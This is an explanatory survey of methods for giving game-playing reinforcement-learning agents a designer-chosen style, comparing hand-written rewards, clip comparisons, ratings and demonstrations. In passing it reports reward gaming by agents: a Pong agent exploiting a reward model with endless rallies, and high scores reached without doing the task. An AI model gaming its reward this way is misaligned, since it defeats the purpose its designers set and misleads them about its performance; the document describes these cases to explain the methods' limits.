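# Specifying the style of a reinforcement-learning agent: preferences, demonstrations and state annotations

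## What a designer needs when asking for a style

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road, and after each step it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Game studios have begun to use this technique for the characters that players meet, where how a character acts can matter as much as whether it succeeds. The person who decides how the character should act, here called the designer, often cannot program or train the agent.

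OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on key concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment. In a simple navigation game, the state includes the positions of the agent, the walls and the goal. An action is what the agent does next, such as a step to the left. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and in current systems it is a neural network. A full run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A short piece of a trajectory is called a segment, or a clip when somebody watches it on video.

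Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The rewards therefore have to express everything the designer wants. Training treats trajectories with equal returns as equally good, however different they look on screen, and it favours an uglier trajectory if its return is slightly higher.

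Style is the manner in which an agent carries out a task that could be completed in several ways. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, compare it to an adverb that modifies a verb. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot may want a room cleaned quietly because a baby is asleep, or quickly because guests are coming. Ordinary training doesn't offer this choice, since it typically yields one near-optimal way of doing the task. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026) define style more formally in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*. They use a criterion, which is a function that assigns a label such as "slow" or "fast" to a piece of a trajectory. An agent has a style to the extent that its behaviour receives the chosen label while it performs the task. They also point out that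 style and performance often conflict. A crawling agent may never match the speed of a running one, so a designer who asks for crawling may have to accept a slower agent.

### The agent that scraped along the walls

In 2021 a team at Microsoft Research built a small prototype around this problem, described in *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*. The agent is a circle on a flat map that has to get around two rectangular walls to reach a goal. Its task reward, the number it receives for getting the job done, depended on how quickly it approached the goal. The shortest path runs right beside the walls, so the agent learned to bump into them and drag along them. This behaviour scored well on the task reward, but the researchers, acting as the designer, wanted a more central route like one a human player might take.

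The traditional remedy, called reward shaping, is to write a second reward by hand. Here that means a penalty for being close to a wall. In experiments, a heavy penalty kept the agent too far from the walls, while a light one had no visible effect. When the two rewards were badly enough balanced, the agent stopped pursuing the goal and moved to the spot farthest from any wall.

Some invented numbers show why finding the right weight is not enough. Suppose the agent loses one point per second, plus w points for every second spent within a metre of a wall. The scraping route takes 10 seconds, 6 of them beside a wall, so the agent loses 10 + 6w points. A central route takes 13 seconds and loses 13 points, while a route just outside the one-metre zone takes 11 seconds and loses 11. The agent goes on scraping if w is below one sixth and follows the edge of the zone if w is above it. No value of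 w makes the central route the best. The designer could widen the zone, but then a narrow corridor would lie entirely inside it, and the penalty there would no longer distinguish the middle from the sides. Each fix needs another condition, because distance from the walls is only a proxy for moving like a person. The proxy also does not carry over to other games. The same team notes that the designer of a stealth game might want characters to creep along the edges of buildings.

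Hand-written rewards can nonetheless capture a style. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) started from agents that crossed a three-dimensional game map efficiently but did not look human. They watched recordings and identified three faults: wild camera swings, collisions with walls and spells of slow movement. They then added a small penalty for each (0.05 points for a collision, for example) and gave the agent finer steps for turning. Judges watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and chose which navigated more like a human. The median judge picked the person 83% of the time against the earlier agents, but only 50% of the time, which is chance level, against the new one. All the agents reached the goal in about the same time, so the task score did not reflect the difference. The study changed the penalties and the turning controls together,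 so their separate effects are unknown, but it does show that shaping has a good chance when the faults are few, visible and easy to name. A designer who wants a character to seem "stealthy" or "boisterous", to take Microsoft's examples, has no such list of faults to penalize.

Writing a reward function is slow even for people with relevant expertise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the researchers behind eight driving publications all described designing their reward functions by trial and error. In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, eleven practitioners with advanced degrees tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match an expert's judgements of recorded landings. The five who saw only the reward totals for each recording adjusted their weights about 50 times on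 average, and agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were very small, and participants could not watch a newly trained agent between adjustments, as a working engineer eventually would, but landing on a pad is also much simpler to specify than moving gracefully.

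Language models can now write reward functions, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) benchmarks methods that use them to do so. It includes a check of 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the available score on the benchmark's own reward, but the two raters, both members of the research team, judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed frantically when they should have walked. The methods were meant to complete tasks, so this is weak evidence about whether a language model could write a good style reward on request. It is better evidence that a high task score doesn't guarantee acceptable movement, even on a task as ordinary as walking.

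### What people who make game agents reported

The Microsoft prototype grew out of earlier interviews. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who created agents for commercial games: seven at large-budget ("AAA") studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. They found participants through personal referrals, recorded more than 21 hours of conversation and sorted the complaints into themes. Seven of the 17 stressed authorial control, meaning the designer's power to decide how a character behaves.

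A designer at a AAA studio gave the most concrete account. The studio's characters ran on behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of hand-written decisions, and its policy was to keep most of the logic inside sealed blocks of code. If the designer wanted one enemy to behave differently from another, an engineer had to write a new block or expose a setting in an old one. Reordering the blocks was one of the few changes the designer could make alone.

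This frustration had nothing to do with machine learning, but a reward function could easily be just as hard for designers to adjust. *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021), the workshop paper on the Microsoft prototype, calls it unrealistic to expect designers to learn enough reinforcement learning to change the code themselves. Electronic Arts, the game publisher, met the same obstacle when it used trained agents to test its games. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) reports that most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions for specific behaviours.

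Training was also slow. One engineer in the interviews had a game that produced five samples of experience per second, but the agent needed a couple of million to learn anything, so a first experiment would run for a couple of weeks. A designer at a research lab said that each round of changing the settings, training and looking at the result took days, and that the lab could run only one round at a time, which limited how many ideas anyone could try.

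Only two of the 17 interviewees were designers by job title; the rest were engineers. The interviews therefore document the engineers' working conditions better than the designers' wishes, and the seven who raised control came from a small sample recruited by referral, so the count can't be generalized to the industry. The delays have also shrunk since then. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a goalkeeper for an Electronic Arts football game that overtook the built-in one in less than a day of training, where a standard algorithm needed four days to draw level. The more efficient training method, which among other things reused recordings of the built-in goalkeeper, shortened the wait between attempts. But turning a goalkeeper's sense of good play into a numerical reward still took extensive experimentation with a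 professional goalkeeper. The reward includes penalties for needless movement, for example, because a human keeper has to save energy and the agent never tires.

### Four parts of control

"Control" in these complaints covers four abilities: asking for behaviour that the agent has never shown, changing one trait without disturbing the rest, predicting what a given input will do, and revising the style later. It is clearer to consider each separately, because a method may supply one without the others.

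Designers need to be able to ask for new behaviour because a trained agent repeats itself. If the navigation agent scrapes the wall on every run, the designer has no recording of a central route to point to. In Jacob and colleagues' study, the designer at the research lab wanted more open-ended exploration of what an agent could do, particularly at the start of a project, before anyone had settled on a goal.

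Changing one trait without affecting others is hard because a single network produces all of the agent's behaviour. After the goalkeeper's main training, experts identified three situations that it handled badly, and the team retrained it on them one at a time. Retraining on the first raised success there from 28% to 78% but cut success in the second from 14% to almost nothing. Retraining on the second then raised success there to 60% and lowered it in the first to 70%. Performance on the ordinary training scenarios fell only from 90% to about 88%. These figures measure goalkeeping skill, and styles may interfere with one another more or less than skills do. The case still shows that an average is a poor guide, because the damage was confined to one situation and a designer would have had to check that situation to find it.

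Designers have trouble predicting how an agent will behave. Before training, they have to set quantities with no everyday meaning. Aytemiz and colleagues ask, for example, what it would mean for the style reward, a second number the agent receives for its manner, to be twice the task reward. After training, charts of rising reward can mislead. Three of the reinforcement-learning practitioners whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed found it hard to tell from such charts how an agent would behave. One explained that a suspiciously high score often meant the agent had found a way to collect reward without doing the task. The only dependable check was to play against the agent or watch it, which they could do only after spending the time to train it.

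Game developers revise their work routinely, and levels and rules can change daily. Aytemiz and colleagues observe that even a small change to a trained agent has traditionally meant retraining it from scratch. Jacob and colleagues had already called for agents that people could adapt quickly after training. Electronic Arts has since cut the time needed for a targeted correction of its goalkeeper to between two and four hours. But Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that each further round of correction raises the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. An agent may therefore lose its style after many revisions.

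A designer has to weigh all four abilities against the work of using them. For interactive storytelling, Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009), in *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, proposed measuring the power a tool gives an author to reach a goal, relative to the complexity of using the tool. One test measured how easily a game could be changed. They enlarged a small adventure game whose events were arranged by a planning program, which meant describing 8 new plot points and 29 new actions to the program. They estimated that the same expansion in hand-written rules would have taken hundreds of edits. A method of teaching style has to be compared in the same way with the behaviour tree it would replace.

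### The question left open in 2021

The Microsoft team stopped asking the designer for a formula, reasoning that people recognise a style more easily than they can describe it mathematically. In the prototype, the designer compares two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the desired style. Each choice is called a preference, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns from these preferences to predict the style reward. Fifty preferences were enough for the navigation task. The prototype uses a separate mechanism to keep the new style from ruining the agent's performance.

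Microsoft Research named two alternatives without building them. The designer could give a demonstration by taking control of the agent and acting out the style, or could write state annotations by labelling single moments of behaviour. For the agent at the wall, the designer would express a preference by picking the clip in which it keeps farther from the wall, demonstrate by steering the circle through the middle of the gap, or annotate by marking the moments of scraping as bad. Each method leaves something for the algorithm to infer. The chosen clip may differ from the rejected one in speed as well as in distance from the wall, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The steered run shows a good route through this map but not what to do on another. The marks locate the fault precisely but do not by themselves show what the agent should have done instead.

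The team could not say which of the three methods, or which combination of them, gives designers the most control. It had not yet tried even the preference method with working designers, and planned a user study as its next step. Five years later, Sestini and colleagues put nearly the same question on the industry's research agenda, with demonstrations, comparisons and reward shaping as the candidates. Writing about characters in finished games, they said the most effective form of feedback "remains unexplored". They note that robotics has done more with human feedback, though mainly to make machines safer and better aligned with what people want. Those standards differ from the one for a game character, which has to look right as it crosses a room.

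## Choosing between clips of behaviour

A single choice between two clips can't specify a style, so the Microsoft Research prototype relies on an algorithm that turns many choices into a style reward.

### How a click becomes a reward

The process starts with an agent that engineers have already trained on the task reward. The agent runs in the environment to produce trajectories, and the designer compares pairs of clips from them, answering "left", "right" or "even" for each pair. An algorithm then fits the reward model to these answers so that it can estimate how strongly any state shows the style. Reinforcement learning resumes with this estimate added to the task reward, which changes the agent's behaviour. The designer compares clips from the agent's new trajectories, and the cycle repeats. Because the agent can already do the task, each cycle only has to change its style, which takes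 far less training than starting from scratch. Designers can also give the same base agent several styles.

The designer never provides a score, only an order, and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted style rewards over the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that the designer prefers the first clip is

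P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which for each pair is −log P(the clip that the designer chose). Suppose the model scores the first clip 2.0 and the second 1.0. It then predicts a 73% chance that the designer prefers the first. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the designer does prefer the first clip, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the designer picks the second. Either way, training raises the chosen clip's score relative to the other's, but the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large when the prediction was wrong. An answer of "even" counts as half a choice for each clip, so here it gives a loss of 0.81 and training moves the scores closer together.

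A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments, so one choice between two-second clips doesn't show which moments led to the preference. Over many choices, the kinds of moment that appear mostly in preferred clips get higher scores, which serve as rewards for individual positions on the map.

### From 900 comparisons to 50

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) were the first to make the older idea of learning from comparisons work with large neural networks on complex tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared clips lasting one to two seconds. The agents started out untrained and never received the real reward. With 700 choices per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks came close to agents trained on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. After 5,500 choices per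 game, the agents had improved substantially on most of them, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level. The contractors took three to five seconds per choice, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

For behaviours without a ready-made reward, the researchers chose between the clips themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800. In the driving game Enduro, where the aim is to overtake, about 1,300 comparisons produced an agent that kept level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. The one-legged run and the side-by-side driving are close to what a designer means by style, since the agent could have run or driven in other ways.

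The same experiments show why the designer has to keep comparing clips as the agent changes. When the team used only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally endlessly. The early clips contained no endless rallies, so the early comparisons could not have provided evidence against them.

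Microsoft Research's navigation agent needed only 50 comparisons, which would take about four minutes to judge at the contractors' pace, plus the waits for retraining. It is unsurprising that this is far fewer than 900, because the agent could already reach the goal, the map was flat and only one trait had to change. The team counted a training run as a success if the agent kept a high enough mean distance from the nearest wall and still reached the goal in an acceptable time. Distance from the wall had failed as a hand-written penalty, but it is a reasonable way to check for a central route. An engineer can compute that distance, whereas a designer who wants a "boisterous" character has nothing comparable to measure. The experiment therefore shows that a few dozen choices can convey one simple trait. The team expected more complex games and styles to need more comparisons. Its members also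 played the designer themselves, so the result doesn't show how well a working designer would do.

### What to show and what to ask

The right clip length depends on the style. A collision with a wall is visible within a second, but a viewer may need half a minute to see that a guard is patrolling cautiously. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robotics tasks and found that they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People took a while just to understand a very short clip, but beyond a certain length their judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team chose the shortest clips in that range.

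Lengthening the clip doesn't solve the whole problem, because the formula adds up the scores of separate moments. If a style lies in the order of events, such as hesitating at a corner and then committing, a reward model that sees only the current state can't detect it without some memory of what came before. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave their reward model the last four observations, and they suggest a network with a longer memory when four aren't enough.

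Researchers disagree about whether to allow ties. Christiano and colleagues accepted "equally good" as an answer and discarded pairs that people marked as impossible to compare. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors each made 50 comparisons per task on two robot-arm tasks and had to pick a side every time. Forcing a choice gives an order for every pair, but ties are useful for specifying style. If a designer calls two clips equally good when they differ in speed but not in distance from the wall, that is evidence that speed is not part of the style, and the loss pulls the clips' scores together. The interface should also vary which clip appears on which side, since *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists order and position effects among the known weaknesses of paired comparisons.

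Most possible pairs of clips are a waste of the designer's time. If the reward model can already predict the answer with 99% confidence, and that confidence is justified, the answer provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when either answer is equally likely. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models on different samples of the choices. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

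Newer methods try to construct informative questions as well as select them. *CRED* (2026) designs the surroundings for the behaviour, so that a comparison can reveal a trait that the usual scenes would hide. In its user study, 25 participants answered only six questions per task. The preferences were simple, such as not carrying an object over electronics or not crossing asphalt, and the researchers fixed them in advance to compare the learned reward with a known answer. A designer with a vaguer style in mind would probably need more questions, but could use the same idea. For example, a map with both a wide hall and a narrow corridor would show whether "central" means far from the walls or midway between them.

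The designer can also rank several clips at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best clip, then of the best of those left, and so on. With three clips scored 2, 1 and 0, it predicts a 67% chance that the top-scoring clip comes first and a 73% chance that the other two then fall in the expected order, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. Ranking four clips gives the order of all six pairs, and the designer watches only four clips. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares the two formulas on a simulated robot arm, but a vision-language model supplies the rankings. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a person can remember four moving clips and order them reliably, which is the harder question for a design tool.

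Another option is to rate one clip at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that a comparison doesn't show whether either clip was good. A designer who dislikes both can at best call them equal. In the paper's method, a person puts each clip into a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Training takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalizes the squared gap between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The ranks are slightly smoothed so a small change in the reward model produces a small change in the loss.

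Kharyal and colleagues tested the method against three comparison-based algorithms and an earlier rating-based one on six simulated movement tasks. Agents trained with the new method learned faster than all the others on three tasks and reached higher final scores on four. Each algorithm received the same number of answers, and since a comparison involves two clips, raters would have had half as much to watch. However, a program produced all these answers from the true reward, so they didn't reflect the changes in mood and standards that can affect human raters. In the team's study with people, eight participants gave 100 ratings per task, chose to use between 4 and 12 rating classes, and reported a low workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7). The new method again did better than the earlier rating method, but no group made comparisons, so the study can't show which format suits people better.

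However, Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores, particularly for behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A designer's standards are also likely to rise as the agent improves, so a route rated "good" in the first round may look mediocre by the fifth. Kharyal and colleagues allow for this by letting classes merge and new ones appear during training. Rising standards affect comparisons less, because the better of two old clips usually remains better. Ratings seem most useful early on, when the designer needs to reject everything on the screen, and comparisons later, when the remaining differences are small.

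### How much control a choice gives

The method's great strength is that the designer only has to recognise the style, without writing code, naming the relevant features or being able to perform the behaviour. This matters for characters that a person could hardly steer, such as a six-legged creature. The weaknesses come from how little information each answer provides. Choosing one clip over the other provides at most one bit. Allowing "even" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits, so the 50 answers in the Microsoft prototype provided at most about 79 bits. Everything else about the resulting behaviour came from the task reward, the structure of the network and chance.

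Part of that missing information is which feature the designer cared about. Suppose that in every pair the clip farther from the wall is also the slower one. A reward model that rewards distance and one that rewards slowness then predict the same choices and have the same loss. If training produces the one that rewards slowness, the new agent may move slowly along the wall. The designer can correct this by rejecting the slow clips beside the wall that will appear in the next round, but that takes another round of training. The designer can't prevent the mistake by asking for a pair that separates distance from slowness. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as a general weakness of learning from comparisons, since users have little control over which examples they see and therefore over what information their answers can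 convey.

The agent can also learn unintended traits for the same reason. If a designer prefers a clip for its central route, the formula also counts that choice as a preference for the pause near the end. Changing the style halfway through is awkward too. Christiano and colleagues keep every past choice in a database and fit the reward model to all of them, so the designer would have to delete the old choices or outweigh them with new ones.

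The most serious limit is that the designer can choose only among behaviours the agent already produces. Rahtz and colleagues encountered this limit in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player has to set a spacecraft down gently between two flags. In each of three runs, a user compared randomly selected clips for 15 minutes. One agent learned to land, but the other two learned to hover because they never produced clips that would have let the user express a useful preference. The team's own interface let the user build simple skills, such as drifting left or cutting the engines, then preview and choose between them at each step of a landing. With 15 minutes of this guidance, agents landed in over 90% of attempts. This method took much more effort in total, because defining the skills had taken about an hour beforehand, but more comparisons of hovering spacecraft would not obviously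 have helped the agents that failed.

The backflip shows that this limit can change with training. An untrained robot is very unlikely to perform one by accident, but the researchers could prefer clips with a little more rotation. Retraining made such clips more common, which gave the researchers better ones to choose from in the next round. The method can therefore produce behaviour that the agent has never shown, provided that visible intermediate steps lead to it, as they did not for the hovering spacecraft.

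The Microsoft procedure saves training time by starting from a competent agent, but such an agent usually varies its behaviour less than an untrained one. An agent that scrapes the wall may occasionally move a few centimetres away from it, and the designer can reward that. It is much less likely to crouch, double back or wait in a doorway, so a designer who wants one of those behaviours needs another way to get clips that show it.

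### When people don't choose the way the formula assumes

So far the designer's choices have been few but correct. People also make mistakes, and they may judge clips on a different basis from the one the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Without this assumption, a mistaken answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 points produces a loss of about 10 and can distort the model badly. With it, no single answer can produce a loss above 3.

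Simulations suggest how much damage mistaken answers can do. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button, using answers from a program that deliberately reversed some of them. An agent that relied on the learned reward alone succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the answers were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. Their method adds the learned reward to a rough hand-written one, here for bringing the arm closer to the object and the object closer to its target, and it raised these figures to 99% and 46%. A designer's agent has similar protection for its task, because the task reward doesn't depend on the designer's answers, but not for its style.

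The same researchers also had five volunteers judge clips of the robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 questions. The interface displayed each clip's task return above it to help with doubtful cases. In pairs like those the team illustrates, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a clip that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The team reports this only for that kind of pair, so it doesn't establish how often people overrule the score across all 400 questions. The result is still encouraging for specifying style, because the volunteers responded to how the movement looked even though they had been told about a task, not a style, and could see the score. It also means that clip choices are an unreliable guide to task performance.

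A more basic problem concerns the quantity that people judge. The Bradley-Terry formula, as researchers normally apply it to clips, assumes that people compare the total reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

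V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the best return still obtainable from a given state. The formula for the choice stays the same, except that the clip with less regret is now the likelier one.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret formula predicts that people will choose the clip heading for the goal 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what they would do.

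To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a grid, with all rewards in dollars, and then asked them to compare clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret formula, 0.62 for the summed-reward formula and 0.69 for guessing. Regret fitted better, but people's choices were still hard to predict, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the observed answer a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for summed reward. Both formulas led to near-optimal agents with several hundred choices, but the regret formula did so more often with between 18 and 90, a range that includes the case of a designer who hopes to finish in 50 comparisons.

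The difference could easily matter for style. Suppose the true style reward is the agent's distance from the wall in metres. In clip A the agent starts against the wall and pulls away, at distances of 0, 1 and 2. In clip B it starts in the open and drifts towards the wall, at distances of 3, 2 and 1. The totals are 3 and 6, so the summed-reward formula gives clip A only a 5% chance of being chosen. A designer might well choose A, because the agent in A is correcting itself and the agent in B is about to scrape the wall. The algorithm would then raise the score for being at the wall and lower the score for being three metres away, the opposite of what the designer meant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when choices are wrongly modelled as depending on summed reward.

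When actions have predictable results, showing the designer two complete runs from the same starting point removes the problem, because the two formulas then agree, as Knox and colleagues show. Many games can reload a saved state, so a common starting point is easy to arrange. However, complete runs take longer to watch, and the reward model has to infer which part of a long run led the designer to choose it. Shorter clips from a common start would at least avoid comparing an agent in trouble with one that has not yet reached the same trouble.

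Knox and colleagues also point out a gap in the standard formula that affects any task with an end. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. A model that gives −1 for scraping and 0 for moving in the open therefore fits the designer's answers just as well as one that gives 1 and 2. But if the task reward takes away one point per second, an agent trained with scores of −1 and 0 still gains by finishing quickly, while one trained with 1 and 2 earns a net point for every second spent in the open and does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero and removing early endings from their tasks, but a game designer usually can't remove the ending.

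A tool can change the question it asks people instead of changing the formula to fit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and varied only the wording, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. Explicit training influenced answers more but was harder to apply. People who had learned to calculate regret in one game didn't do so in another, and reported more difficulty concentrating. People trained to judge by summed reward did so, but in the original game their answers produced worse reward functions than untrained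 people's answers did, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the summed-reward formula.

These participants knew the correct reward in dollars. A designer judging a style has no such figure, so the effects may not be the same size. The wording of the question still deserves care. A designer asked "Which clip shows more of the style?" tends to look at where the agent is and choose the one drifting through open space towards the wall, while "Which agent is handling its situation more in the style you want?" tends to lead them to the one pulling away from the wall.

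## Taking control and showing the style

A designer who wants the navigation agent to wait in a doorway may never see a clip of it waiting there, but can take the controller and make it wait. The recording of this demonstration lists each state and the action the designer chose in it. It can contain behaviour that the agent has never produced and would be unlikely to find by trial and error. The algorithm then has to use a few minutes of recording to learn a policy that also works in states the designer never visited.

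### Copying the designer's actions

The most direct method, behavioural cloning, treats the recording as a set of solved exercises, with each state as a question and the designer's action as the answer. The policy network gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a | s) over all recorded pairs,

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the designer's action a in state s. Suppose the designer pressed "left" at a certain spot. A policy that gives "left" a 25% chance there has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Cloning needs no reward, and the game doesn't have to run during training, so it is fast.

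Errors can compound when the policy runs by itself. A small error takes the agent to a state slightly unlike any in the recording, where its next action is less reliable and may take it further away. Suppose a run has 300 decisions and the policy gets 1% of them wrong while it is on the designer's route. The chance of a flawless run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Suppose also that the agent never returns to the route after an error, because the designer never left it and so never showed how to return. The chance that the agent is off the route after t decisions is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the run gives an average of 206 decisions after which the agent is off the route.

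A policy with an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would spend about 41 of the 300 decisions off the route. In a run twice as long it would spend 149 off the route, nearly four times as many, because a first error is more likely and more decisions can follow it. Learning to recover helps more, since a policy that kept the 1% error rate but could get back to the route within five decisions would spend only about 14 of the 300 off it.

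A designer who steers through the middle of the gap records no examples of an agent beside a wall, so a cloned agent that drifts there has no demonstration to copy.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is an algorithm that collects the missing examples. It trains a policy on the first demonstrations and runs it. The designer then supplies the right actions for the states the policy reached, and the algorithm adds them to the data and trains again. After a few rounds, the data cover the states that the agent's mistakes lead to.

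### Training agents by playing

*Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a DAgger-based tool for level designers, developed at Electronic Arts. The designer plays through a level, watches the trained agent try it, and corrects a fault by taking the controller back and playing again. The team compared this method with reinforcement learning in three scenarios on a three-dimensional map. In the first, the agent had to open a door with a button. In the second, it had to follow a set route that involved riding an elevator, creating a bridge and shooting down a wall. In the third, it had to cross a large city along a demonstrated path.

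The table compares the agents trained by playing to agents trained on a carefully hand-written reward that led them through intermediate goals. The last column gives the Fréchet distance between the agent's path and the demonstrated one. If a person walked one path and a dog the other, neither turning back, this distance would be the length of the shortest leash that could connect them throughout.

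| Scenario | Training | Success | Training time | Distance from the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Playing | 95% | about 1 minute | 6.8 |
| Door | Hand-written reward | 95% | 4.5 hours | 8.1 |
| Set route | Playing | 90% | about 4 minutes | 7.7 |
| Set route | Hand-written reward | 92% | 13.6 hours | 9.5 |
| City | Playing | 81% | about 13 minutes | 46.1 |
| City | Hand-written reward | 86% | 4.1 hours | 16.8 |

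Agents trained with a simpler reward, for getting closer to the goal, never completed the second or third scenario. Training by playing was far quicker and, on the two shorter routes, kept agents slightly closer to the demonstrated path. In the city, however, these agents strayed much farther from the path than those trained with the hand-written reward. The intermediate goals in that reward already described a path, but writing them took expertise that most designers lack.

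The researchers also surveyed 16 professional game and level designers online, who rated nine possible qualities of such an agent from 1 to 7. The ability to explore beyond the demonstrations came first, at 6.8, while exact imitation came second to last, at 4.6, and control over the agent's behaviour came last, at 4.2. These ratings are weak evidence about characters that players meet, because the survey concerned agents for testing levels, which are useful when they find what the designer overlooked. One respondent wrote that showing an agent how to recover from a mistake "should not be on the level designer". That objection applies to characters too, yet DAgger depends on that kind of input.

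DAgger also can't compensate for a person's poor play. Rahtz and colleagues used 15 minutes of a person's time to train an agent with it in Lunar Lander, where the spacecraft is very hard to steer. The agent descended, but it often crashed or missed the landing area.

### Inferring a reward from the recording

An algorithm can infer the purpose behind actions instead of copying them. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring the reward signal behind an expert's behaviour and then training an agent to maximise it. In a common version, the algorithm guesses the reward, trains an agent on it and compares the agent's behaviour with the recording. If the designer stayed two metres from the nearest wall on average and the agent stays only 0.4 metres away, the algorithm raises the reward for distance and trains again. It stops when the agent's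 averages match the designer's.

A reward can be useful where copied actions are not. For example, a reward for keeping away from walls still applies on a new map with the walls in other places, but "turn left here" does not. However, many rewards are consistent with the same recording. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good, including the designer's. Every method that infers a reward from a recording therefore needs a rule for choosing one. If the designer moved slowly while keeping to the middle, the algorithm may reward slowness too. It also has to train an agent after each revision of the reward, which takes a long time if the game runs slowly.

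### Training against a discriminator

A third approach, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), replaces the explicit comparison of averages with a neural network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the designer's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent receives a style reward whenever the discriminator classifies the agent's behaviour as the designer's. As the agent improves, the discriminator must learn subtler differences, which the agent can then correct. Training the two networks against each other can be unstable.

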